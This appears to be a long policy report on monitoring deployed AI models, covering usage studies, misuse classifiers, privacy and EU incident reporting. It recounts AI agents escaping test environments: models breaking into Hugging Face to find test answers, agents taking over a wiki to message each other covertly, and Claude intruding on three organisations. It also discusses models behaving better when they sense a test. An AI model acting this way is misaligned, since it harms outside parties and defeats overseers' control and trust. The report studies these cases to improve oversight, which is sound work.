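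A grader with constant faults does less harm to a comparison, since it misjudges both versions in the same way and the errors largely cancel. Kaplan notes one exception, when a change affects only things the grader cannot detect. A constant grader's marks can also fail to reflect what people need. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an AI evaluation organisation, paid four maintainers of the software projects to review repairs that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs. NAAIMES recommends comparing an AI grader with human judgement on a representative sample. For medical notes, this means doctors should mark some of the answers themselves.

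### Models that recognise a test

Research in 2025 found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found this in all 12 models it tested, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of six models also differed between tests and real use.

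A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. In some experiments, models behaved better when they thought somebody was watching. Kaplan found no less change on the questions that looked most like a test than on the others, though he could not rule out an effect. The problem is most serious for tests of whether a model deceives people or helps criminals, where good behaviour during the test could hide bad behaviour later. It matters less for a task that the model can't do well either in testing or in use.

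A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, but it can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of such a remark doesn't show that the model was unaware. A gap between test results and real use is a better sign. If the note-taker makes errors in 1% of test notes and hospitals find errors in 5% of a random sample of real ones, either the model behaves differently in tests or the test notes are too easy. Basing test questions on real consultations, with the patients' consent, would make the test harder to recognise and closer in difficulty to real use.

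### A different version from the one customers get

The same model can give noticeably different results on different hosts. One host may store the weights with less numerical precision to save money, limit how much text the model can read, or have a fault in its software. NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. This works only for well-known tests, because private questions have no published scores.

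A host might also secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect this from the text alone. The method sends 200 requests and looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the named model at any normal setting. Each check cost less than 16 cents in host charges and took a few minutes of computing. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the check detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups. The auditor has to calculate how likely the named model was to write each answer, which presumably requires a copy of the model, so the method best suits open-weight models.

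For other models, the simplest precaution is to test as a customer. An evaluator with special access from the developer can also buy an ordinary account and send some of the same questions through it, at times neither the developer nor the host knows in advance. If the two sets of scores differ more than scores from two runs of the same version normally do, the developer's test results don't apply to what the hospital is using.

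## Studying how the model is really used

Re-testing covers only the questions a tester thought to ask. Researchers have to study real use to learn what people ask a model and what happens afterwards. They can draw on several kinds of evidence, each with its own gaps.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Exact amounts of use, hour by hour | Traffic on other companies' servers, and what people did with the answers |
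| Automatic summaries of conversations | Uses and problems nobody had thought of | Rare events |
| Donated conversations | The full text, open to outside researchers | People who would never donate |
| Surveys | Use of any model, including private copies | Whatever people don't notice or won't admit |
| Field studies and trials | Effects on work, patients and customers | Other workplaces, and newer versions of the model |

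A log is the host's record of each request, typically with the time, the account, the model version and the text. Counting requests is easy and reveals little about individual users. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans grew from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. To find out what the messages are about, a person or a program has to read them, and there are far too many for people to read, even if users would accept it.

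### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's answer is to have AI models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that turns a large sample of conversations into a map of topics:

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out private details. A request for help with one named patient's discharge letter might become "write a medical letter".
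2. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers, chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups neighbouring summaries into clusters.
3. It discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads some of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
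6. A model sorts the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can browse as a map or a tree.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 at 2024 prices. To measure its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects. When staff checked the summaries of 200 real conversations, 96% were accurate. Most errors were in long conversations with several topics, some of which the summary left out.

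Clio's main advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. In one case it found a large cluster of requests from many accounts, all for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after launching a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and in the months before the 2024 US elections, because it could not predict what people would try.

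Clio would be less likely to find a fault like the missing "not", because it groups conversations by what people wanted, and a wrong medical note has the same topic as a correct one. An analyst could have Clio record whether the user complained about the answer, but this works only if the user noticed the error.

Chatterji and colleagues did something similar for ChatGPT, using a classifier to look for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. By July 2025, good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was above seven for self-expression, which includes talk about relationships, and only 2.7 for technical help. People find out quickly when code doesn't run, but they may like bad personal advice, as users did when GPT-4o was sycophantic.

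### What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and classified one message from each. Software first removed personal details, then a language model assigned the message to fixed categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. The sample left out deleted conversations, conversations on business and education plans, and those of users who gave their age as under 18 or had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

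In its Economic Index, Anthropic uses methods like Clio's to study Claude. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million consumer conversations and a million API records during one week in February. By the June edition, the latest, Anthropic (2026) was sampling continuously and had begun to classify what each conversation produced.

| | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Claude, consumer service |
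|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 73% not for work (June 2025) | 42% personal, 12% coursework (February 2026) |
| Programming | 4.2% of messages | 35% of conversations matched tasks in computing and mathematical jobs |
| Most common uses or outputs | Practical guidance 29%, writing 24%, seeking information 24% | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% (spring 2026) |

The two companies define their categories differently, but the gap in programming is too large for that to be the only cause. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different kinds of users. A regulator who saw only one developer's figures would get a misleading picture of how people use AI.

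A small percentage of messages can also be a large number. Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but at June 2025 volumes that is about 50 million messages a day.

Neither study shows how much hospitals, banks or employers depend on a model. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in each occupation, but someone who asks for help with code may not be a programmer. In a survey for the June edition, 23% of respondents had management jobs, while 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Managers presumably use Claude for writing and analysis, which Anthropic matches to other occupations.

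The ChatGPT study comes closer, because it linked messages to the jobs of about 130,000 users. The job data came from public sources, and the researchers could query it only through a "clean room", a secure system that returned only totals for groups of at least 100 people. Getting information and making decisions were among the five most common work activities in messages from users in nearly all occupations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree were for work, compared with 48% from those with a graduate education.

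Documenting and recording information was the most common activity in work-related messages (18.4%), so a shared defect affecting this task could reach many sectors.

The API figures are more useful to sector regulators. The March edition found that tasks in sales outreach and automated trading had at least doubled their share of Claude's API traffic in three months. A financial regulator could respond to the growth in trading by asking firms what they are doing, well before any incident.

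Counting conversations is becoming less informative as models work for longer by themselves. On Claude's chat and Cowork services, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, which carries out longer jobs, the median is a single human prompt. Claude Code also splits a job into many small API requests, which the index labels as separate tasks, so one programmer's work can look like the work of many people.

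How often people use a model for a task is also a poor guide to how much that task matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on 207,049 sessions of scientific research with Claude. Data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7% of sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

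### Conversations that users donate

Outside researchers can't check these figures against the original messages, because the companies keep the messages private. They can use public collections instead, such as WildChat, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models and collected a million conversations from people who agreed to share them. Chatterji and colleagues used WildChat to compare their classifiers with human judgement, and published the classifications of 100,000 of its messages so that others could examine them.

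People who donate their conversations aren't typical users. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found a large share of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, many users were testing what the models would refuse to do. Donated conversations are therefore good for checking a method or finding examples of a fault, but poor for estimating how common anything is.

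A more targeted donation scheme could suit sector regulators. A bank customer could send in the exchange that led to a wrong decision, with the model version attached. Medical notes are harder to collect this way, because a doctor can't donate a patient's half of the conversation without the patient's consent.

### Why most alarms are false

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns across many conversations. A host can find such cases by running a classifier over all its traffic and flagging any conversation that looks harmful.

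Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among 10 million conversations, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 99. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right is

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

If a share p of conversations is harmful, and the classifier flags a share s of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When harm is this rare, catching the last 1% of harmful conversations barely changes this share, while halving the false-alarm rate f nearly doubles it. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations.

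Reviewing the flagged conversations is usually easier than building such a classifier. Suppose a second model examines each one more carefully, confirming 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
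| Confirmed, if the reviewer passes 1% of false alarms | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Confirmed, if the reviewer passes 10% of false alarms | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |

At five minutes per conversation, a person would need about 840 hours to read everything the classifier flagged. Reading only the 194 conversations in the better of the two review scenarios would take about 16 hours but miss five more cases.

The result depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the classifier. It sees conversations that one model has already misclassified, and even unrelated models tend to share errors, so 10% may be more realistic than 1%. Anthropic's classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because the names and addresses resembled attempts to track someone. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A person would see these mistakes at once, but a second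 model with similar training might well repeat them.

Clustering also helps with false alarms. Once Clio has grouped the alarms, a reviewer can look at a few from the Dungeons & Dragons cluster and correct the classifier, which is much faster than dismissing hundreds one at a time. A host that monitors the CV screener's traffic would need to do this early, or reviewers could miss other alarms among the many false ones from that product.

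False alarms also hide trends. If harmful conversations doubled from 100 to 200, the classifier's alarms would rise from about 10,100 to 10,200, which is within ordinary random variation. After the better review, confirmed cases would rise from 194 to 288, a clear increase. A host should report confirmed cases as well as raw alarms.

### Asking firms and workers

Surveys can reach people whose use doesn't appear in any developer's logs, such as employees of a bank that runs its own copy of a model. But people don't always know how they use a model, or report it truthfully. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Chatterji and colleagues mention a study that collected posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora and concluded that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI, but people who discuss their chatbots online are probably not typical users.

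The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of up to 20 of their sessions, leaving out anyone with fewer than five. Only 12% of respondents were women, and roughly 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. The results describe regular Claude users and can't be generalized to all workers.

In the survey, 86% said AI made them faster. People who handed over whole tasks said they were learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic points out that such self-assessments can't rule out a loss of skill. This is a serious limitation for the hospital, because a doctor who has stopped noticing errors in draft notes will sincerely report that the drafts are good.

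Official records avoid part of this problem. According to Chatterji and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard analysed large surveys of chatbot use together with Danish administrative labour-market data. Workers then have to report only whether they use a chatbot, and researchers can look up what happened to their jobs.

### Business traffic and private copies

Tamkin and colleagues excluded all business customers from their published results, and the ChatGPT study excluded business plans. The Economic Index covers API traffic, which Anthropic (2026) describes as mostly business use, but only requests that go directly to Anthropic. If the developer in the earlier example published a similar index, it could include the CV screener, which runs on the developer's servers, but not the note-taker or the complaints system, which run on a cloud company's servers. Some customers also have contracts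 under which the host keeps no data.

The software firm behind the note-taker could study this traffic without showing it to the developer. It could run its own version of Clio, or a simple classifier, inside its own systems and pass on only the totals. Clio's basic techniques are well known, and the cost is low. The main obstacle is that the firm has little reason to do this unless a customer or regulator asks.

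Open-weight models on private hardware are harder to study. Tanjaya and Pratt found little evidence that anyone tracks how people use open models. A regulator can ask a bank to count its own use and will probably get an answer, but criminals won't report theirs. This is one more reason to test open models thoroughly before release. Stein and colleagues suggest watching online content for AI outputs with the help of watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as coming from a model. That could reveal large numbers of fake reviews, but not the private letters that the bank's complaints system writes.

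### Effects outside the conversation

Some effects of using AI models don't show up in conversation logs, which record what agents write but not how much of it anyone reads. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer. By August, AI agents were working six interactive hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees built tools to monitor the agents instead.

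Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This method is better than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, who may differ in other ways, but it can't separate the effect of the tools from that of other changes in the same months. Junior technical positions also became a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, but a fast-growing AI company might have made that change for other reasons, and few workplaces resemble it.

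A randomised trial can separate the effect of the note-taker from the effects of other changes. Suppose 40 clinics want the tool. A health authority could pick 20 at random to start now and let the others start six months later. Reviewers who don't know which clinics have the tool would then check a sample of final medical records from both groups against recordings of the consultations. They should check the final records because an error in a draft does no harm if the doctor corrects it.

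Such a trial requires checking many records. If 2% of records contain an error without the note-taker and 3% with it, the formula for re-testing gives about 3,800 records per group, and the trial would need more than that because records from the same clinic tend to resemble each other. Detecting rare injuries would take far more records. The model may also change during the trial, so the software firm should either keep the version fixed or record which version wrote each note.

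Trials of this kind are rare, even for medical devices. Practitioners who spoke to Rao and colleagues repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies. A regulator can't run a trial for every product, and should probably reserve trials for products that could seriously harm people without anyone noticing.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages. Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% of raw Claude conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. Most users don't expect a company to analyse what they write. If they feel watched, they may stop asking for help they need.

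Anthropic replies that analysts see only the descriptions of clusters. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, a model found private information in 10% of the conversations, about 1.5% of the first summaries, and none of the final descriptions. The model had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

That is good evidence against frequent accidental leaks, but not a guarantee. Clio relies on several imperfect layers of protection because differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a result, is hard to apply to written descriptions. Models do both the summarising and the checking, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that failures could be correlated across stages.

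Private details could leak through a deliberate attack as well as by accident. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. This minimum protects someone only if the other conversations in the cluster come from ordinary users. An attacker with enough accounts could in principle write most of them, using text designed to draw out the details of one real conversation. A host that publishes cluster descriptions should first let outsiders attempt this attack on artificial data.

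The ChatGPT study was safer in one respect because its classifiers could only choose from fixed labels, so no description of a conversation could leak. But fixed labels can't reveal a use nobody has thought of. A host could use labels for routine counts and run something like Clio only occasionally, for example after a major update.

None of this reassurance applies when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, because it then drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can also trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. This is limited surveillance, and the argument for it is that it prevents harm. The base-rate calculation matters here too. Without a second stage of review, staff would read about 10,000 harmless conversations to find 99 harmful ones, but a good second stage would cut that to about 100.

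The regulator can avoid much of the privacy problem for the hospital, the bank and the employers by asking for less data. The minimum set of measures for the three products does not require any conversation to leave the organisation that already holds it. A minimum group size, like the 100 users in the ChatGPT study, would prevent a small clinic's total from identifying one patient.

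## Collecting incident reports and acting on them

Random samples and summaries of conversations miss most rare faults, so the people who see one have to report it. Suppose a doctor tells a patient not to restart her blood thinner before an operation on Friday. The AI note-taker leaves out the "not", and the doctor signs the note without noticing the error. On Wednesday a nurse brings the tablets, the patient objects, and the nurse checks with the doctor and corrects the record. Unless the nurse also reports the error, nobody outside the ward will hear about it.

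### Recognising and recording an incident

If a medication error in an AI-drafted note nearly harms a patient, it counts as an incident. The nurse may not see it as one, because the doctor signed the note and the mistake looks like the doctor's. Hospitals already have forms for medication errors, and adding a question about whether AI drafted the text would separate these cases from the rest.

The hospital should then save the recording, the transcript, the draft, the signed note and the model's version, because the software firm may delete recordings after a few weeks and some hosts keep no data. The EU Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter* warns that information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time the developer hears of the incident. Developers therefore have to keep records before anything goes wrong.

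Deployers have the same problem when the fault lies with a supplier. A hospital that learns in June of a fault at its supplier in May needs to know what it was running at the time. Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* discusses an attack in May 2026 in which someone published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, an open-source software library, affecting two OpenAI employees' devices.

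### How serious it is

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), EU law defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters because a person nearly always acts on the system's output before anyone gets hurt.

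Two separate duties use this definition.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Makers of high-risk AI systems |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities |
| In the example | The developer, if its model is large enough | The maker of the CV screener; the note-taker's maker only if the product counts as a medical device |
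| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | From December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products |

Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, as a European Parliament summary explains. Until those duties apply, the authorities will receive a report about the CV screener only if another law requires it or the developer chooses to send one.

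Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. The Code of Practice does, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out its deadlines for a first report:

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
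| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. For deaths and disrupted infrastructure, it starts as soon as the developer reasonably suspects that the model was a cause. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model, the evidence and the developer's response, as far as the developer knows them. The developer can also use it to recommend what the authorities should do. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report has to explain the root cause and describe any related pattern, such as earlier near misses.

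The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and X has signed the safety chapter, which contains the deadlines. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed. Meta is still legally required to report incidents, but not within a fixed number of days.

The blood-thinner note would not be a serious incident under this definition, because the nurse caught it. If the patient had taken the tablets and bled badly, the developer would have had 15 days to report it. The case of the applicant who lost a job over a misread visa answer probably wouldn't count either. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, under Article 73, interference with fundamental rights is reportable only if it is large-scale,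 such as discrimination by recruitment software. The bank customer's disputed payment would have to be very large to qualify.

A fall in accuracy also has to lead to one of the four outcomes before it counts as a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance lists accuracy drops, misclassifications and downtime as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*.

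These thresholds keep the number of reports manageable, but they exclude most of the incidents a central body would need to find a shared defect. In the earlier example, hospitals reported 12 errors from the new version of the model. If one such error in 50 seriously injures somebody, there is a 78% chance that none of the 12 would be reportable. A hospital should therefore rate an incident by what could have happened and how many other people the same fault could affect. A near miss in a product that drafts a million notes a month deserves a prompt investigation. The sectors can send the central body monthly counts of the minor cases.

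### Whether the model or the product is at fault

The hospital tells the software firm, which can check where the word "not" was lost. If the word is on the recording but missing from the transcript, the speech recognition dropped it. If it is in the transcript but not in the text sent to the model, the firm's software probably truncated the transcript of a long conversation. If the model received the word but the draft lacks it, the cause is the model, the firm's instructions to it, or both.

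To separate those, the firm can run the same transcript 50 times on each of the old and new versions of the model. Suppose the new version drops the word six times and the old version never does. If both versions were equally likely to drop it, all six failures would come from the new version only about one time in 75. If the new version still drops the word when the firm sends only a plain request to summarise the text, the firm's instructions aren't the cause.

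This test is slightly unfair to the new version. The firm chose the transcript because the new version had failed on it, and the old version may fail on others. The firm should confirm the result on a few hundred other transcripts that contain negations, chosen without looking at how either version handled them.

Anthropic did something similar after its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) notes that the test environments were misconfigured. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation and ran it again. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. This suggests that the set-up, although it had let the models out, was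 not solely to blame.

The developer needs the version, the settings, the failure counts and an example it can run. The firm should replace the patient's details with invented ones and check that the example still fails. If the developer doesn't respond, in the EU the firm can also complain to the European Commission. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes three channels that the Commission has opened: one for complaints from the public, one for firms that build on general-purpose models and one for whistleblowers. The channel for firms covers breaches of developers' legal duties, such as missing documentation, so a complaint that the model misreads negations might not qualify.

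### Warning other sectors

Once the fault appears when the model is run without the firm's instructions, a central body can look up which other products use the same version and warn their makers. A useful warning gives the version, the date it appeared and the sign to look for. It should also include a few invented test texts, such as a CV whose author says she does not need a visa, so each firm can try them in its own product the same day.

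The body should send a warning before it is certain that the fault is real. If 300 firms each spend two hours checking for the fault, a false warning wastes 600 hours. Even if three in four warnings were false, each firm would spend only eight hours on checks for every real defect found. The larger danger is that firms start to ignore frequent warnings, which is a good reason to reproduce the fault before sending one.

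If an attacker could exploit a fault, the body should tell the developer first and allow time for a repair, because a public warning would also inform attackers. When OpenAI's models found software flaws in July, OpenAI reported them to the vendor first.

### What public databases can add

The central body can also search public databases for similar cases. The AI Incident Database groups press articles and other reports about the same event under one numbered entry. The OECD's monitor relies mainly on news coverage, and AI wrote the summary in its entry on the Claude intrusions.

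Incident databases are useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had considered. They are very poor at showing how common a harm is, because an event is usually recorded only if somebody noticed it, connected it with AI and wrote about it. A wrong medical note that a nurse corrects, for example, will almost never appear. An entry about Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly compromising a company's systems has 16 reports, while an entry about several language models allegedly endorsing suicide as an option to a person in distress has one. The difference reflects press interest more than the size of the harm.

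The databases also don't record how much people use each model. Suppose one lists 12 incidents for model A and three for model B. If people sent A 4 billion requests and B 500 million, B's rate is twice as high, at six incidents per billion requests compared with three for A. But if journalists cover one in ten of A's incidents, because it is famous, and only one in 50 of B's, the true rates would be 30 per billion for A and 300 for B. The number of entries is therefore not a sound basis for ranking models or sectors without data on how much people use them and what share of incidents they report.

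A legal duty to report reduces selection in which incidents get reported but doesn't remove it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for the most advanced models. OpenAI's account of an intrusion in July 2026 shows that even a well-equipped company can report late.

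### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the purpose. The models were supposed to work in isolation. Instead they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. An internal research model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

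| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An internal team sees the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, then blocks some routes and resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents begin to run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
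| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

The intrusion itself was detected after eight days. But one team had seen warning signs about seven weeks before the alert, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. This happened inside one company that had all the logs, and the same thing happens between sectors when a hospital and a bank each see part of a defect.

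In its first account of the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it before the two companies' teams made contact. Hugging Face had also gone to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own*. OpenAI later found that the models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services, and started to notify the owners.

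Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. But Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the companies' incidents became public, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Both accounts could be accurate, since the Commission can hold a confidential notice that members of Parliament haven't seen.

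It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to tell the EU at all. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this probably puts the intrusion outside the reporting duty. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports uncertainty about how that applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. The case for a duty is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, was involved. It would be much weaker if only the unreleased model had been involved, although the harm to Hugging Face could have been the same.

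American state laws may not have required a report either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can establish all this without the information a report is supposed to provide. They propose that developers report events that are unexpected, show advanced dangerous abilities or reveal a failure of safeguards, even if nobody was harmed.

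Under a wider definition of an incident, developers would have to spend time on reports during an emergency, and those that look hardest for trouble would report the most and seem the least safe. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a short notice at first and the details after they have dealt with the problem, and that they be allowed to combine and anonymise minor cases. They also want minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a developer can't avoid reporting problems by not looking for them. These changes would address most of these problems, but they depend on an authority with enough staff to read the reports.

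In another case from 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so again none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, which won't say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions.

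### The intrusions by Claude

According to Foo, Anthropic disclosed Claude's intrusions into three organisations' systems on 30 July, at least three months after they began in April. Anthropic accepts that Claude's actions were misaligned, meaning they went against its developer's intentions, but judges that they were narrow in scope. Each case involved a single copy of Claude, which kept working on its exercise and never tried to hide what it had done. In some cases it tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

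Outsiders can struggle to recognise what an agent has done. If an agent under test sends a false tip about a murder to a police website and the police ignore it, nobody is harmed and none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. The tip is still a near miss, because a detective who believed it could have wasted days or suspected an innocent person.

The police would also have difficulty noticing the cause, because they have no contract with the developer and a false tip from an AI model looks much like one from a person. When an agent acts on other people's websites, its operator may be the only party that can detect the error, so the operator should regularly search the agent's logs for submitted forms and sent messages.

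After the intrusions, Anthropic temporarily halted training, strengthened its security and made organisational changes, according to the OECD entry. Halting training may slow a developer's research, but it doesn't take a product away from customers. Suspending a product that hospitals depend on is a harder decision.

### Choosing a remedy

Suppose the developer has moved all the note-taker's traffic to the faulty version, and a repair will take two weeks. Doctors will produce half a million notes in that time. At the rates in the earlier example, the new version leads to 6 reported errors per 100,000 notes and the old one to 1. Assume also that:

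- writing a note by hand takes five minutes longer than correcting a draft;
- checking every "not" takes 30 seconds a note and catches half of the errors;
- a fifth of the notes deal with medicines or allergies, and they contain four fifths of the errors.

| Remedy | Reported errors from the tool in two weeks | Extra hours for doctors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 |
| Warning to check every "not" | 15 | 4,200 |
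| Restriction, with no AI drafts about medicines or allergies | 6 | 8,300 |
| Return to the earlier version | 5 | Almost none |
| Withdrawal of the note-taker | 0 | 41,700 |

Returning to the earlier version is clearly best here. Withdrawal would prevent five more errors, but preventing each one would take more than 8,000 hours. Doctors would also make some errors in the notes they wrote by hand. Withdrawal makes sense when no safe earlier version exists, or when a single failure could be disastrous.

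A warning is the fastest remedy and takes the developer almost no effort, so developers will tend to prefer it. But it puts the burden on doctors, and it becomes less effective as they get used to it. It works best for the first day or two, while the developer prepares a better fix. OpenAI used a similar stopgap for the sycophantic GPT-4o, changing the system prompt before it restored the previous version.

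Returning to an earlier version isn't always so easy. If the update closed a security hole, going back would reopen it. Other firms may have rewritten their instructions to suit the new version, and their products could break when the old one returns. A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the previous version available for several months, so that the note-taker can go back to it while other products stay on the new one. If the developer has already retired the old version, the software firm may have to switch to another company's model and test its whole product again, which could take longer than the two-week repair.

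Choosing a restriction requires knowledge of the sector. The developer can't easily tell which notes mention medicines, but the software firm can turn off the part of the product that handles them, and doctors know which parts of a note they can safely write themselves. For the CV screener, a sensible restriction might let the model rank applicants but not reject anyone until a person has read the application. At the bank, staff could read every reply that mentions a payment before it goes out.

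The European Commission can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

A developer can recall a model that runs only on its own servers by switching it off. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. It could do this because it had never released the weights.

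Nobody can do the same with open weights, because each copy runs without any connection to the developer. The developer can remove the weights from its website and ask other platforms to remove them too, but this only prevents new downloads from those sites. It doesn't affect existing copies, including those that people have modified and shared under other names. For the same reason, the theft of a closed model's weights is hard to undo.

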